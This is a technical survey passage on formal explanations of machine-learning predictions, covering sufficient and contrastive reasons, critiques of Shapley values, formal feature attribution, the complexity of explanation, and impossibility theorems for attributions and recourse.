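The set S is not sufficient exactly when changing the features in R can change the prediction, that is, when R is contrastive. A sufficient reason must therefore contain at least one feature from every contrastive reason, and any set that does so is sufficient. The minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal sets with this property, and the same holds with "sufficient" and "contrastive" swapped. Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, trace this duality to Reiter's work on diagnosing faults.

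In the running example, (1, 1) is the only one of the four corners with output 3. Changing either feature there changes the output, so the minimal contrastive reasons are {x1} and {x2}, and the only sufficient reason is {x1, x2}. For numerical outputs, one often allows a tolerance. If outputs within 2 of each other count as equal, x1 = 1 is sufficient because it guarantees an output of 1 or 3.

A minimal sufficient reason is not necessarily the smallest one. The function "x1, or both x2 and x3" has two minimal sufficient reasons at (1, 1, 1), {x1} and {x2, x3}. Finding some minimal reason can be much easier than finding the smallest.

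### Strict, probabilistic and baseline sufficiency

The definition above is strict, since it covers every input, including combinations of values that never occur. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, point out that this can make sufficient reasons too long to be useful. Two weaker standards are common:

- Probabilistic sufficiency requires the prediction to stay the same with probability at least δ when the features in S are fixed and the others vary at random.
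- Baseline sufficiency requires only that the prediction stay the same when the features outside S take their baseline values.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) also uses robust sufficiency, which is strict sufficiency restricted to inputs within a small distance of x.

Take the function "x1 or x2" at (1, 0), where the output is 1, and let all four inputs be equally likely.

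| Features fixed | Strictly sufficient? | Probability that the output is 1 | Sufficient with baseline (0, 0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | No | 3/4 | No |
| {x1} | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| {x2} | No | 1/2 | No |
| {x1, x2} | Yes | 1 | Yes |

The only minimal strict reason is {x1}. With δ = 0.7, however, the empty set is sufficient but {x2} is not. Fixing more features can therefore make a probabilistic reason insufficient, which never happens under the strict definition.

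### An irrelevant feature with a nonzero Shapley value

A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason. By duality, it also belongs to a minimal contrastive reason. In the example, x2 is irrelevant at (1, 0) because x1 = 1 alone guarantees the output.

The probabilities in the table are also the values of v under uniform inputs, since the output is always 0 or 1. The Shapley values are therefore

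φ1 = ½·[(1 − 3/4) + (1 − 1/2)] = 3/8

φ2 = ½·[(1/2 − 3/4) + (1 − 1)] = −1/8.

Marques-Silva and Huang argue that Shapley values mislead people. If a Shapley value measures a feature's importance for a prediction, it should be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

Their argument relies on worse examples than this one. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) uses a function of two binary features that returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it returns −1/2 if x2 = 0 and 3/2 if x2 = 1. At (1, 1), only x1 is relevant. The average output is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 5/4 with x2 fixed at 1, and 1 with x1 fixed at 1. Fixing x1 therefore adds 1/4 if it is fixed first and subtracts 1/4 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is zero, while that of x2 is 1/4.

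Marques-Silva and Huang also describe an imaginary college that uses a model to predict how many activities a student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students it predicts zero, unless they study arts, in which case the number depends on whether they come from a city. The table gives the Shapley values for an honours science student from a city, under two versions of the model.

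| Prediction for non-honours arts students (not from a city, from a city) | Honours | City | Field of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.50 |
| 2, 3 | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.22 |

Only honours status is relevant in either version, and the two versions treat honours students identically. Yet the most important feature in the second row has no importance in the first.

The problem also occurs with continuous outputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a continuous function of two real-valued features in which the relevant feature gets a score of 0 and the irrelevant one gets 1/2.

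To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant Boolean function of four features. More than 99% of the functions had an irrelevant feature with a nonzero Shapley value for some input. In more than 55%, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) formally defines these failures. The complete reversal in the first row of the table, where every relevant feature gets zero and every irrelevant one gets a nonzero value, never occurred with four binary features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

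### Two different questions

These calculations are correct, so the dispute is about what a Shapley value should mean. The dummy property guarantees a value of zero only for a feature that never changes f. Logical irrelevance is a weaker condition because it concerns a single input. At (1, 0), x2 is irrelevant to "x1 or x2", but it decides the output whenever x1 = 0.

The Shapley value of x2 includes the ordering in which x2 is revealed while x1 is still unknown. In that ordering, learning that x2 = 0 lowers the chance of an output of 1 from 3/4 to 1/2. Averaging over the four possible baselines gives the same Shapley value of −1/8, all of which comes from the baseline (0, 1), where the output is 1 only because x2 = 1.

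Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues had drawn this distinction in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020), before the critique appeared. On their account, Shapley values describe a feature's average importance around an input, and minimal sufficient sets describe what is decisive for that input alone. Their example is a model that scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9. Computing Shapley values by removing words gives 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". The minimal sufficient set is {"very", "good"}. "Nice" has about three times the Shapley value of "very" because it would determine the score if "good" were missing, but it does not affect the score of the full review.

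Sufficient sets can also obscure how a model reached its output. Another of their models adds up the scores for different aspects of a beer. One review scores +1 for appearance, +0.6 for smell and −0.6 for taste, for a total of 1. The appearance alone gives the same total, so the minimal sufficient set omits the smell and the taste, although the model used both. The Shapley values include smell and taste, but don't make it clear that they cancel exactly. Camburu and colleagues suggest reading the two explanations together.

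The critics have a stronger case against some common descriptions of Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey write that marginal Shapley values show how the prediction would change if one forced a feature to its baseline value. At (1, 0), forcing x2 to any value leaves the prediction unchanged, yet its Shapley value is −1/8. Their description fits the full effect of a feature, but a Shapley value averages the feature's effects over orderings.

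*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers a different objection, that the mismatch comes from using minimal instead of smallest sufficient reasons. Most of the counterexamples have only one minimal reason, which is therefore also the smallest. The paper adds that Shapley values fail to match adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the prediction changes.

### A value function built from sufficiency

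In *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, the critics Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) later traced the fault in SHAP scores to their value function rather than to Shapley's theory. Their replacement value function sets v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient reason and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

The Shapley values of this game are zero exactly for the irrelevant features. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so no contribution is negative. If a feature belongs to a minimal sufficient reason, adding it after the other features in that reason raises v from 0 to 1, so its average contribution is positive. A feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient reason never raises v, so its value is zero. For "x1 or x2" at (1, 0), the new values are (1, 0).

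The drawback is that v no longer measures how much the output changes. On the corners of the running example, with no tolerance, only the full set is sufficient, so the new values are (1/2, 1/2) and no longer show that x1 has an effect of its own. Losing this information is an advantage for a classifier with unordered classes, because its ordinary Shapley values depend on the arbitrary numbering of the classes.

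Létoffé and colleagues compared the two scores using a tool called nuSHAP, measuring how well their rankings of the top five features agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree on a small dataset of iris flowers and about 0 for a neural network on handwritten digits. The two scores are defined differently, so low agreement does not show that either is wrong.

nuSHAP checked sufficiency only on the sampled inputs. A set of features passes if no sampled input with the same values for those features has a different prediction. A feature that rarely takes the same value twice may pass on its own because no other sampled input shares its value. The same sparsity distorted the conditional Shapley values of the diabetes model.

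### Counting the reasons a feature appears in

Yu and colleagues derive an attribution more directly from sufficient reasons. They define a feature's formal feature attribution (FFA) as the proportion of minimal sufficient reasons that contain it. A weighted version counts each appearance in a reason S as 1/|S|, so shorter reasons contribute more to a feature's score.

They illustrate it with a small model that predicts whether a person earns less than $50,000. For one man with a bachelor's degree, the minimal sufficient reasons are {education, working hours} and {education, marital status}. The FFA is 1 for education, 1/2 for both working hours and marital status, and 0 for every other feature. LIME and SHAP both gave weight to the man's family relationship, which is irrelevant, and neither ranked education first.

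For "x1, or both x2 and x3" at (1, 1, 1), the four scores are:

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weighted FFA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value, sufficiency game | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Shapley value, uniform inputs | 5/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

All four identify every feature as relevant, but they differ in how much more weight they give x1 than x2. Plain FFA gives the two features equal weight, although x1 is sufficient alone and x2 is sufficient only together with x3. Logical relevance determines which features score zero, but not the values of the other scores.

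Computing FFA exactly requires a complete list of the minimal reasons. Yu and colleagues build the list with the help of duality:

1. Find a minimal set Y that contains a feature from every sufficient reason found so far.
2. Check whether changing the features in Y can change the prediction. If it can, Y is a contrastive reason, and the algorithm records it.
3. If it cannot, the features outside Y form a sufficient reason. Drop features from it until it is minimal, and add it to the list.

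In the income example, suppose the search has found only {education, working hours} and picks Y = {working hours}. Changing the hours alone cannot change the prediction, so the other features must contain a new sufficient reason, {education, marital status}. One can stop the search at any time and compute the shares from the reasons found so far, but those shares depend on which reasons the search found first.

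### Networks trained to give sufficient reasons

Searching for a sufficient reason after training is slow, and it tests the model on unnatural mixtures of inputs. Bassan and colleagues therefore train the network to supply the reason itself, a method they call sufficient subset training. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network reads x and returns a prediction together with a score between 0 and 1 for every feature.
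2. The features that score at least 0.5 form the set S.
3. The features outside S receive new values, and the network reads the altered input.
4. The loss combines the error of the first prediction, a penalty if the second prediction differs from the first, and a penalty on the sum of the scores, which keeps S small.

The new values depend on the kind of sufficiency wanted. They come from a baseline, a random draw, or an adversarial attack, which searches for the small changes most likely to alter the prediction.

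Bassan and colleagues compared these networks with three post-hoc searches on ordinary networks. Anchors and SIS are well-known methods for finding sufficient sets, and the third search uses gradients. The image datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the table, the first number in each pair is the share of the image in S, and the second is the share of test images for which S remained sufficient under attack.

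| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Seconds per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98%, 97.5% | 20.88%, 86.5% | 20.29%, 88.9% | 119 |
| SIS | 2.35%, 98.1% | 0.87%, 84.6% | 0.15%, 77.3% | 262 |
| Gradient search | 40.36%, 97.6% | 60.70%, 92.4% | 78.97%, 90.9% | 267 |
| Trained network | 1.42%, 99.3% | 12.99%, 90.4% | 0.46%, 80.9% | about 0.0001 |

The gain in speed is very large, though each training step takes about twice the usual computation. On MNIST, the trained network gives the smallest and most faithful sets. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its sets are a compromise between small ones that often fail and large ones that usually hold. Accuracy rose slightly on MNIST but fell by 1.96% on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% on ImageNet.

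On text, the trained networks chose larger sets than SIS, and those sets were sufficient far more often. For SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the networks kept 39% of the words, and the prediction stayed the same in 95.9% of cases when the rest were masked. SIS kept 12.7% of the words, and the prediction stayed the same in 49.3% of cases.

These comparisons involve different networks, so they don't show which method explains a given network best. The attack also changes each pixel only slightly. If a network withstands such an attack on the whole image, even the empty set is a robust sufficient reason, so a small S may be due more to the network's robustness than to a well-chosen explanation.

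With random masking on MNIST, the trained network kept 0.65% of the pixels, about five per image, and its prediction stayed the same in 99.1% of cases when all other pixels were random. Five pixels can hardly depict a digit, but the same network learns both to choose the pixels and to classify the image from them, so its choice may encode the label, as in select-then-predict models.

### Complexity as a measure of interpretability

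Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turn the cost of explanations into a definition. One class of models is more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if answering that question belongs to a lower complexity class. They study models with binary inputs and outputs, and four questions:

| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
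|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the prediction? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| How small can a sufficient reason be? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get the output 1? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A perceptron is a linear model that returns 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. The networks have ReLU neurons. Polynomial means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. No polynomial algorithm exists for the other entries unless P = NP. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are believed to be harder still, and #P is the class of counting problems corresponding to NP.

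The function "x1, or both x2 and x3" illustrates the perceptron entries. It is a perceptron, since it returns 1 when 3·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 ≥ 3. At (1, 1, 1), the features matter in the order of their weights. To find the smallest sufficient reason, one fixes features in that order until the sum stays at 3 or more even if all the others are zero, which here takes only x1. To find the smallest change, one flips features in the same order until the sum drops below 3, which here takes two flips. Counting is harder because it requires finding how many combinations of weights reach the threshold, and ordering the features does not give that number.

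For a decision tree, counting is easy because each leaf covers a known number of inputs. Checking a set S is also easy, since one only has to ignore the branches that contradict the fixed values and see whether the remaining leaves agree. Starting with all features and dropping unneeded ones one at a time therefore yields a minimal sufficient reason in polynomial time. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still hard, because dropping features in different orders can produce sets of different sizes.

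The measure agrees with the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, although the counting question does not distinguish perceptrons from networks. It does not rank trees against perceptrons, since each is easier on one question. Barceló and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest change is harder for deeper networks, for example those with 36 layers instead of 6. This result depends on the further unproved assumption that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse.

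For neural networks, accepting a set larger than the smallest one barely makes the problem easier. Bassan and colleagues prove that with n features, it is NP-hard to find a baseline or probabilistic sufficient reason within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size, for any ε > 0. Returning all n features already comes within a factor of n, unless the empty set is sufficient.

### When are Shapley values tractable?

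For a linear model without a threshold, marginal Shapley values have a simple formula, wi·(xi − E[Xi]). Adding the threshold makes them intractable. Completeness means that the Shapley values under uniform inputs sum to f(x) minus the average output. The average output of a perceptron determines how many inputs get the output 1, so a fast algorithm for the Shapley values would also count these inputs quickly, which is a #P-complete problem. The same argument applies to neural networks.

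Shapley values are easier to compute for decision trees, at least when the features are independent. By linearity, one can treat each leaf separately and add the results. For a single leaf, v(S) is a product with one factor for each feature on the path. If the feature is in S, the factor is 1 or 0, depending on whether the feature's value satisfies the leaf's condition; otherwise, it is the probability that the condition is satisfied. The Shapley formula depends only on the total of these products for each size of S, and one can compute those totals in polynomial time by adding one feature at a time.

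Marques-Silva and Huang cite a polynomial-time algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits, which can be used to check the estimates of tools such as SHAP. They report experiments that found almost no correlation between the estimates and the exact values.

The corrected scores are harder to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier. Computing any score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features, including FFA, is at least as hard for those classifiers, because the score shows whether a feature is relevant.

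### Why global reasons can be cheaper than local ones

One might expect a whole model to be harder to explain than a single prediction. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, a paper for the International Conference on Learning Representations, prove the opposite for probabilistic reasons. A set S is a global sufficient reason if the probability that fixing S preserves the prediction, averaged over all inputs, is at least δ. For "x1 or x2" with uniform inputs, the local and global probabilities are:

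| Features fixed | Local, at (1, 0) | Global |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| {x1} | 1 | 3/4 |
| {x2} | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| {x1, x2} | 1 | 1 |

Fixing x2 first lowers the local probability, but fixing a feature never lowers the global one. If a share p of the inputs with given values on S have output 1, then two inputs drawn at random from that group have the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits the group into parts whose shares average to p. Because the expression is convex, the average probability of agreement cannot fall.

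This makes a simple search reliable. The search starts with all features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the probability least, as long as the probability stays at or above δ. When no single feature can be removed, no larger group can be removed either, so the remaining set is minimal.

The search can stop too early when it looks for local reasons. Let f be 1 when two independent features are equal, let each feature be 1 with probability 0.1, and take the input (1, 1) with δ = 0.8. Removing either feature alone lowers the probability that f = 1 from 1 to 0.1, so the search keeps both. Removing both gives a probability of 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, which is above δ, so the empty set is sufficient.

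For decision trees with independent features, finding a minimal global reason takes polynomial time, while finding a minimal local one is NP-hard. The same gap exists for neural networks and tree ensembles if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. If the features are independent, a search that adds features one by one finds a global reason whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest possible. For local reasons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed approximation factor unless P = NP.

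The global result does not offer a computational shortcut for answering a local question, because a set of features that preserves 95% of predictions on average may fail for the one application a rejected applicant wants explained. A minimal global reason may also not be unique. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) established that for δ = 1 there is exactly one, and it contains every feature that is not strictly redundant. For lower δ, the number of minimal global reasons can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ, and the search returns only one of them.

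### A tree with a billion leaves

The parity function on 30 binary features returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A decision tree for this function must test every feature on every path, so it needs 2³⁰ leaves, about a billion. A neural network can compute it with one hidden layer of 30 ReLU neurons. Decision trees are still the more interpretable class by the complexity measure.

This happens because the measure counts time relative to the size of the model. Three of the four questions take time polynomial in the size of the tree, but that size is about a billion. Rewriting any network with 30 binary inputs as such a tree would make these questions formally easy, but the function would be the same and the rewriting would use up all the time saved.

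The measure also does not account for the length of the sufficient reason. Every input to this function has only one sufficient reason, which contains all 30 features, whichever model computes the function. In other huge trees, a single path may test only five features, and those five are a sufficient reason that anyone can read, even though the whole tree is too large to read.

Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case and depends on the questions chosen, and they don't claim that it captures what people mean by interpretability. The analysis compares classes of models as the models grow and does not rank two particular models. For a neural network with ten binary inputs, a computer can list all 1,024 combinations of input values and answer every question in the table almost instantly.

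## What an attribution does not let a user infer

People use attributions to judge how a model would treat other inputs, although attributions lack the guarantee of a strict sufficient reason. An applicant who sees a large negative attribution for income may conclude that earning more would help, and an auditor who sees a zero attribution for a feature may conclude that the model ignores it. Several theorems show when such conclusions fail, but each applies only if its premises hold.

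### No better than guessing

Suppose a user has the attribution for an input x and wants to know how the output responds when feature j changes by at most δ. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this as a hypothesis test. There are two candidate behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". A test is any rule by which the user turns the attribution into one of these answers, possibly with the help of a coin. Two numbers grade it:

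- Specificity is the lowest probability of the answer "rising" among all models in the class that rise.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of the answer "falling" among all models in the class that fall.

A user who ignores the attribution and answers "falling" with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which sum to 1. By the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear attribution achieves a higher sum.

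"Linear" here concerns only sums of one-feature functions. If f(x) = f1(x1) + ... + fd(xd), feature j must receive the attribution it would receive if fj were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values are both complete and linear in this sense, so the two properties are compatible. The theorem is sometimes misreported as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, for example in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026).

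The theorem has two premises about the setting:

- Feature j can vary continuously around x, and at least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the range the user asks about.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine the behaviours in question near x with straight lines further away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

A one-feature example shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Let f(x) = x, and let g rise linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then fall linearly to 1 at x = 1. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 for both. But the slope at x = 1 is +1 for f and −2 for g. A user who sees only the attribution must answer "falling" with the same probability p for both functions, so the specificity is at most 1 − p and the sensitivity at most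 p.

The general proof gives the attribution any chosen value by changing the model only away from x. With several features, the model it uses is a sum of one-feature functions. For example, h(x1) + x2 has attributions (2, 1) at the point (1, 1), the same as the running example, whenever h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 2, whether h rises or falls at 1. The failure therefore doesn't depend on interactions between features. It also occurs right around x, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem only guarantees a failure in some neighbourhood.

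A zero attribution also does not let a user infer that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. Such a criterion is either applied or dropped, so the premise of continuous variation does not hold, but the inference can still fail. In the earlier example, x1 − 2·x1·x2, feature 1 has a Shapley value of zero at (1, 1), although resetting it changes the output.

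### How often does this happen in practice?

The theorem concerns a test's worst case, so a test that fails on only one model in a million counts as a failure. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average case, using models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these models. The proof assumes that the baseline has mean zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result. With other baselines, the share can be much smaller.

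Their experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test inputs. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the output actually changed. They tested whether the attributions could be used to tell if raising or lowering the feature increased the output more, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

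Part of this result comes from how the researchers read the attributions. In the first task, they treated a larger attribution as a stronger reason to raise the feature. This fails even for f(x) = x, because at x = −1 with baseline 0 the attribution is −1, although raising x raises the output. Dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from the baseline would correct the sign. The same problem may explain why Integrated Gradients did worse with the average input as its baseline than with every feature at its minimum, since no input lies below the minimum. The image tests have a different weakness, because they concern single pixels while the SHAP software they used removes pixels in groups. The theorem covers every way of reading the attribution, so these problems don't affect it, but the experiments probably understate what a careful user could learn.

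### Asking the model directly

A user who wants to know what happens when a feature changes can change it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works when the slope of f never exceeds a known bound L. Suppose the output is zero at x, and the user wants to know whether it reaches ε anywhere within a range of length δ. If it does, it must stay above zero for a distance of at least ε/L on each side of the point where it reaches ε. Each random query inside the range therefore detects the change with probability at least 2ε/(Lδ), provided that point is at least ε/L from both ends of the range.

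With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this probability is 0.4, so five queries detect the change 92% of the time. When ten features can change together, the probability per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, and a 90% chance of detection takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that no test can do much better in the worst case. SHAP and Integrated Gradients still fail for models that satisfy the bound on the slope.

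Querying also requires access to the model, which a bank has but a rejected applicant usually does not. But for someone with access and a question about one feature, querying takes less computation and is more reliable than computing Shapley values.

### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user learns anything from an explanation. They represent what the user already knows as a class of possible models, such as all decision trees. The prediction at x narrows this class to the models that make the same prediction, and the explanation may narrow it further.

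An explanation is informative if it rules out behavior on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. More exactly, consider the combinations of outputs that models can produce on n inputs drawn at random. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, the models consistent with both the prediction and the explanation can produce fewer combinations than those consistent with the prediction alone.

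Under this definition, the gradient of a linear model is informative, because the gradient and the prediction together determine the whole function. A decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Observing a zero at x rules out only trees that split exactly at x, and the remaining trees can still produce any outputs on the sample that were possible before, so the gradient is uninformative.

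The main results depend on how much the user knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree | Functions whose gradient is bounded and changes at a bounded rate |
| Marginal Shapley values | Trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees of limited depth |
| Rule that holds for some but not all inputs it covers | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
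| Rule that holds for every input it covers | | Trees of any depth |
| Some input with a different prediction | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Nearest input with a different prediction | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The rules in the table are anchors, which give ranges for a few features and the share of inputs in those ranges that have the same prediction as x. An anchor without exceptions is a sufficient reason stated in ranges instead of exact values. It is informative because it fixes the prediction for a whole region. Knowing the nearest input with a different prediction also fixes the prediction for a region, since every closer input must have the same prediction as x. Practical tools search for this input heuristically, so the one they find may not be the nearest.

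Shapley values at x depend only on the average output and on f at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. When features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such an input. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled input in its own tiny leaf, give it any output, and keep the Shapley values at x unchanged. The argument also works for additive models, even though Shapley values recover the exact height of each curve at x, because the height at one point doesn't determine the rest of the curve. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of gradients or Shapley explanations remains uninformative for the same classes.

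This notion of informativeness counts only what the user can exclude with certainty. An anchor that holds for 95% of the inputs it covers is uninformative for deep trees, since a finite sample might happen to contain only exceptions, but most people would find the 95% very useful. Similarly, completeness lets a user compute the model's average output from the Shapley values, but this does not count as informative because no finite sample can contradict the average with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from high probability to future work. The notion is also lenient, because an explanation is informative if it excludes some behaviour in even a tiny region around x. The positive results therefore do not show that the explanation answers any question the user has.

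The table also includes a condition missing from a result by Bilodeau and colleagues, who state that the gradient always detects local sensitivity within a small enough neighbourhood. In their proof, they choose the neighbourhood to suit one model. No single neighbourhood works for every model in a rich class, because some models are flat at x and steep right beside it. The missing condition, a bound on how quickly the gradient changes, excludes such models.

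### Equally good models, different rankings

So far the model has been fixed. Often, though, a user wants to learn about the world or about whatever model the next round of training will produce. When two features are strongly correlated, many models predict almost equally well while relying on them to different degrees. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. Caraker and colleagues derive an impossibility from it for rankings of features by importance, with three properties:

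- Faithful: the ranking places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features. This has nothing to do with attributions that sum to the prediction.

Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are almost identical in the data, so that the models f = x1 and g = x2 predict equally well. A complete ranking of the features puts one of them first, say x1. If the ranking is stable, x1 also comes first for g. But g uses only x2, so the ranking is not faithful to g. If the ranking puts x2 first instead, it is not faithful to f for the same reason.

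This argument is the whole proof, and it needs only two models that rank the features in opposite ways. They don't have to be equally good, but without that condition the result would be trivial, since nobody expects good and bad models to share a ranking. Completeness isn't strictly necessary either. Under the definition above, a faithful ranking must put x1 first for f and x2 first for g, so faithfulness and stability already conflict. Completeness matters only if a tie counts as faithful, which is how Caraker and colleagues treat ties when they look for ways around the result.

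Two families of methods rank features by importance. The first explains a single model, so its ranking may change after retraining. If the data and the training procedure treat two features alike, each ranks above the other in half of the runs. The second averages importance over many models and reports a tie when the averages do not differ clearly. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging SHAP values over 25 models reduced the share of reversed pairs from 18.7% to 3.7%.

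Caraker and colleagues state that no third family exists. But their proof excludes confidence intervals and probabilistic rankings, and they dismiss some other methods as suboptimal without showing that those methods are impossible. Alphabetical order, for instance, is useless as an explanation, but it is stable and complete and belongs to neither family.

The average attributions of f and g at (1, 1) are 1/2 for each feature, which fairly summarizes what equally good models do but describes neither f nor g. If a lender has deployed f and tells an applicant that both features mattered equally, the lender is wrong about the model that made the decision. Naming only x1 would be correct for f, but the lender might have to name x2 after retraining on the same data.

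Caraker and colleagues found such unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. How unstable they are depends on the training method. Sparse linear methods such as Lasso tend to keep only one of two correlated features. In gradient boosting, the feature chosen first gains an advantage in later trees. In a random forest the trees are independent, so importance evens out between the two features as the number of trees grows. In theory, boosting uses the favoured feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the other, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9 this gives 5.26, but the measured ratio for one-split trees was 1.99, so the formula is only a rough guide.

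The proof assistant Lean has checked the impossibility theorem. The full formalisation contains 305 theorems and uses 16 axioms, but the core result needs none of these axioms and assumes only that models with opposite rankings exist. The formula for boosting depends on axioms, including one that assumes a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees use it. Lean can verify what follows from that axiom but not whether real models satisfy it, and the measured ratios suggest that they satisfy it only loosely. Formalising the work also exposed two inconsistencies in an earlier version of the axioms.

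Conditional removal partly avoids this problem. Let x1 and x2 be normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. At (1, 1), the conditional Shapley values of f = x1 are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2, and those of g = x2 are the reverse. With ρ = 0.9 they are 0.55 and 0.45, compared with 1 and 0 under marginal removal. The order still flips between the two models, so the theorem applies, but each feature's value changes by only 0.1. A user needs the values, not just the ranking, to see how small this difference is. If the features are exact copies, they tie, as shown earlier, and the conflict disappears.

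### Recourse and stable advice

Recourse means advice on what to change to get a better decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can always provide recourse and also give similar advice to similar people. They assume that the user can move at most a distance δ from x and has a target, such as raising the output by τ. An attribution provides recourse if it points from x towards some reachable input that meets the target, whatever the attribution's length. If no reachable input meets the target, the attribution may be anything. The second requirement, robustness, means that the attribution varies continuously with x.

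Let f(x) = x², and suppose a user can move x by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving right by 1 changes the output by 2x + 1, which is enough if x is at least −0.25. By symmetry, moving left by 1 is enough if x is at most 0.25. If the sign of the attribution is to show the user which way to move, it must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. A continuous attribution must then be zero somewhere in between, where moving either way would work but the attribution indicates neither.

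The theorem extends this to any reach δ and any target that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, apart from trivial cases. For each there is some continuous model on which every attribution method fails at least one of the two requirements. Different methods fail in different ways:

- SmoothGrad returns 2x for this function, which is continuous but gives no advice at x = 0.
- Any complete attribution with baseline 0 returns x². At x = −2 this is positive, although only a move to the left helps.
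- Pointing to the nearest acceptable input always provides recourse, but it can jump. If a classifier accepts everything outside a circle, the advice reverses as the input crosses the centre.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem using a profile-picture check that accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture with almost no contrast, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced a flat map. Making the background lighter or darker would have helped, but none of the maps showed this.

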